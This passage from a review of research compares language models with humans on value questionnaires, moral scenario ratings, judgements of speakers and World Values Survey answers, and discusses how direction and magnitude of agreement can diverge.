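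A single ratio also obscures large differences between personas. The right-wing persona lowered universalism by 2.47 points on a six-point scale, while the corresponding human difference was 0.12. The choice of baseline matters too, because a population average lies roughly midway between men and women, but a model's ordinary profile need not lie midway between its male and female personas. The next table avoids this problem by comparing opposed personas with each other. Its figures are calculated from the published average shifts on the 40-item questionnaire.

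| Difference | Cosine with the human difference | Length relative to the human difference |
|---|---|---|
| Younger minus older | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Left-wing minus right-wing | 0.86 | 13 |
| Female minus male | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| University minus no university | 0.48 | 1.0 |

The models' contrast between left and right points in roughly the same direction as the human contrast but is 13 times as long. The education contrast matches the human one in length but is only moderately similar in direction. The female persona seemed almost unrelated to the human pattern when compared with the ordinary profile, but it matches that pattern much more closely when compared with the male persona.

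In the reply probabilities, by contrast, the persona shifts have a mean cosine of −0.03 with the human differences, and Song and colleagues call them directionally incoherent. But the published shifts for opposed personas are nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.93 for gender, 0.92 for politics, 0.89 for education and 0.86 for age. All eight personas, including the right-wing one, raised benevolence, universalism and self-direction and lowered achievement. Opposed human groups tend to differ from the average in opposite directions, so the same shift agrees with one group and conflicts with the other. The two cosines largely cancel out, which brings the mean close to zero even though the shifts are not random.

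More likely, adding any persona changes the reply probabilities in much the same way, and which persona it is matters less. Subtracting the average shift of each opposed pair would show whether a smaller, more human-like difference remains. This requires the original sizes of the shifts, because the published shifts all have a length of 1.

The weak relationship between questionnaires and replies does not seem to come from the replies. Song and colleagues checked this on the people who had originally rated the replies, holding out a different fifth of them each time, and found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. The test is still limited because the models chose among fixed replies that nobody had written for the personas. A model might express a persona's values more clearly in its own words, or it might only write in a different style.

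### High correlations over moral situations

Some studies compare judgements of situations instead of scores for values. Each dimension of the profile is then a described act, scored by how right or wrong it is judged to be. A high correlation across these acts shows that people and models tend to judge the same acts more harshly or more leniently, but not that they give loyalty or fairness the same weight.

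Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person, and found a correlation of 0.95. This early result encouraged researchers to use models in place of human participants, but Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) dispute its implications in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*.

When the acts range from terrible to admirable, a model can come close to a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings by making only coarse distinctions. Suppose the human ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and a model sorts the acts into three equal groups (bad, neutral and good) and gives every act in a group that group's average human rating. Its correlation with people would be $\sqrt{1-1/3^2}$, or 0.94, but it would rate yelling at a server the same as assault if both fell into the bad group.

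Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises research led by Matthew Grizzard and published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers had text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, and GPT-4o rate 60 moral, immoral or neutral situations, then compared the results with average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones, but there were clear gaps between them in 52 of the 60 situations.

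The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better, which is over-differentiation across acts. They also rated neutral acts as better, which stretching the ratings around a neutral point would not cause. Stretching does not affect a correlation, and the higher ratings for neutral acts would lower it only slightly.

One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. Ohio State University describes this clumping as a lack of nuance, since situations that people judged very differently received identical scores. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because the mean of many whole-number ratings can take far more values than a single rating. Whatever the cause, the clumping would barely affect the correlation. If the ratings were evenly spread, a model that used only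 nine scores could still reach a correlation of 0.99.

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the agreement in direction was as reliable as it looked. They argue that Dillion and colleagues' scenarios use wording that is common in training data, so a model could match human ratings of them without responding to new situations as people do. They changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. In one scenario, they changed the reason someone cuts off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him".

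People's average rating of that act rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral. GPT-4o-mini's average barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When an elevator door closed on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's ratings changed from disapproval (−2.36) to mild approval (1.22), but the model's rating was still negative (−3.28).

The next table covers the first eight scenarios that Schröder and colleagues list. All figures are calculated from the published means for people and GPT-4o-mini.

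| Wording | Pearson correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Changed | 0.43 | 3.19 |

Eight scenarios are too few to estimate the result for all 30. On these eight, the model matched the human pattern with the original wording but was more extreme than people on every scenario. With the changed wording, it also got the pattern wrong. Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies after rewording even for Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. They conclude that researchers need to check a model against human answers for every new use.

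### How strongly models judge speakers

Mühlenbernd's study of precise and approximate numbers measures the direction and strength of each effect separately. In the human experiment, 371 people each read one of six everyday dialogues and then rated the speaker on six traits. The speaker gave either an exact or an approximate number to a listener who either needed precision, such as an insurance agent, or did not, such as a curious friend.

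The human ratings showed ten statistically significant effects. Five were overall differences between speakers who gave exact numbers and speakers who gave approximate ones, for example in competence. The other five were interactions, in which the advantage of an exact number was larger when the listener needed precision. For each effect, Mühlenbernd checked whether the model's difference had the same sign as the human one, then calculated the effect size ratio, which is the size of the model's difference divided by the size of the human one. Because the ratio uses differences, raising all of a model's ratings by the same amount doesn't change it. The ratio ignores signs, so direction has to be checked separately.

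GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the sign of all ten effects right under every prompt, but the strengths of the effects varied widely. The table gives the average distance of the ratio from 1, so a distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Example that considers the speaker's wording in context | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
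| Request to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

A ratio cannot fall below 0, so a model that only understated effects could not have an average distance above 1. Gemini's 1.48 must therefore include some large exaggerations. GPT-4o-mini's 0.39 could reflect exaggeration or understatement, but the individual ratios show that its overall differences between exact and approximate speakers were about as large as the human ones or smaller. Exaggeration is therefore common in language models, but not universal.

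Asking the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced the exaggeration in Claude and Gemini. Adding a worked example increased it in both, perhaps because it drew attention to the contrast between wordings. Using both together improved concordance, RMSE and the average distance for all three models, although Gemini did better with the request alone. The signs were already right in every case, so a test of direction alone would not have detected any of these changes.

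Mühlenbernd also compared the models with individual people's ratings instead of averages. RMSE rose in every case, for example from 0.81 to 1.54 for GPT-4o-mini when given the same instructions as people. He takes this as evidence that averaging did not create the models' errors. However, squared RMSE rose by about 1.7 for every model and prompt (calculated from the published figures). This constant is the variation between people, whose ratings differ from their own average by about 1.3 points, so the increase provides no information about the models.

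### Two distances that can disagree

Aspects of agreement other than direction and magnitude can also diverge. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared several measures of agreement using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He put the questions to four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries.

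Two of the measures, mean squared difference and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, are common in this field. Mean squared difference compares the model's answers with the human average. It is RMSE before taking the square root, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KL divergence compares the full distributions of answers, so it also reflects disagreement that an average hides. It is 0 only if the model chooses each option as often as people do.

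Over all models, languages and countries, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 and a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Libovický describes this relationship as weak in the abstract, but "moderate" fits the overall figures better. The relationship was weak for Llama 3 (Pearson 0.28, Spearman 0.39) and very strong for Mistral (0.83 and 0.93). The choice between these measures therefore affects conclusions more for some models than for others.

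The next table shows results for the US sample. "Most probable" means the model always output its most likely next word, while "sampled" means it drew words at random according to their probabilities, over many runs.

| Model and prompt | Answers | Mean squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | Most probable | 0.098 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3, number only | Sampled | 0.073 | 2.99 |
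| Mistral, reasoning first | Most probable | 0.188 | 1.95 |
| Mistral, reasoning first | Sampled | 0.022 | 0.26 |

Sampling moved Llama 3 closer to people by one measure but further away by the other. For Mistral, both measures improved greatly. Its mean squared difference with sampling was 0.022, an RMSE of about 15% of the scale, which is within the range of differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). With the most probable answers, Mistral differed from Americans more than Germans differ from Iranians (0.069). Mistral could therefore appear to be either a close match or a very poor one in a study that used only one method of generating answers.

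Both measures treat every question separately. Libovický adds a third, the self-correlation distance, which compares how answers to different questions correlate in people and in a model. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for a model, then measures the distance between the two sets.

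Mistral's apparently excellent result looks much worse on this measure. Its self-correlation distance from the US sample was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, because its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. Llama 3, with the same reasoning prompt and sampling, was further from the human averages (0.059) but had a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29). Across all the results, self-correlation distance correlated at −0.39 with mean squared difference, so results closer to the human averages tended to have less human-like correlations between answers. However, each run was one continuous conversation, so the models could see their earlier answers and may have made later ones fit them.

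Libovický's study shows that replacing one distance with another can change the conclusion. The results also depend on the number of runs. He found that mean squared difference needed about 100 sampled runs to become stable and KL divergence needed several hundred, while most of the earlier studies he lists used ten or fewer. His study does not show how often direction and magnitude disagree, because none of its three measures is a cosine or a correlation between the human and model averages.

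### Where direction holds and where it fails

Models matched the direction of the human contrasts but exaggerated their size in four of these comparisons: the gap between agency and the other themes, most of the questionnaire personas, the moral situations in their original wording, and Claude's and Gemini's judgements of speakers. The human contrasts in these cases were mostly large or familiar. People clearly disapprove of most of the immoral acts, and common stereotypes assign different values to young and old people.

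Models matched the direction of human profiles less reliably when the contrast was subtle or the test was less familiar. Without agency, the average ratings of an ideal AI had almost no correlation with the human pattern. Changing a few words in the moral scenarios made GPT-4o-mini's responses differ from people's. Personas from opposite groups shifted the reply probabilities in much the same way. In the Q-sort study described earlier, the models' average sorts also matched the human viewpoints only weakly.

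Models exaggerate magnitude more often than they understate it, but the size of the error is uncertain because most studies compare models with human averages, which flatten differences. Averaging doesn't explain all of the exaggeration, though. The differences between left and right were group averages for both humans and the seven models, and the models' difference was still 13 times as large. Magnitude was about right in GPT-4o-mini's judgements of speakers and for the education personas, although the direction was doubtful for the personas.

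The studies tested different generations of models. Lau and colleagues have by far the broadest sample, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models released in December 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Song and colleagues used open models from 2024 and 2025 because their method needs access to the probabilities of whole replies. Libovický's four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mühlenbernd's three models date from 2024 and 2025, and the two models that produced the 52 gaps in moral judgement are older. None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026, so they cannot show whether current models still exaggerate human priorities.
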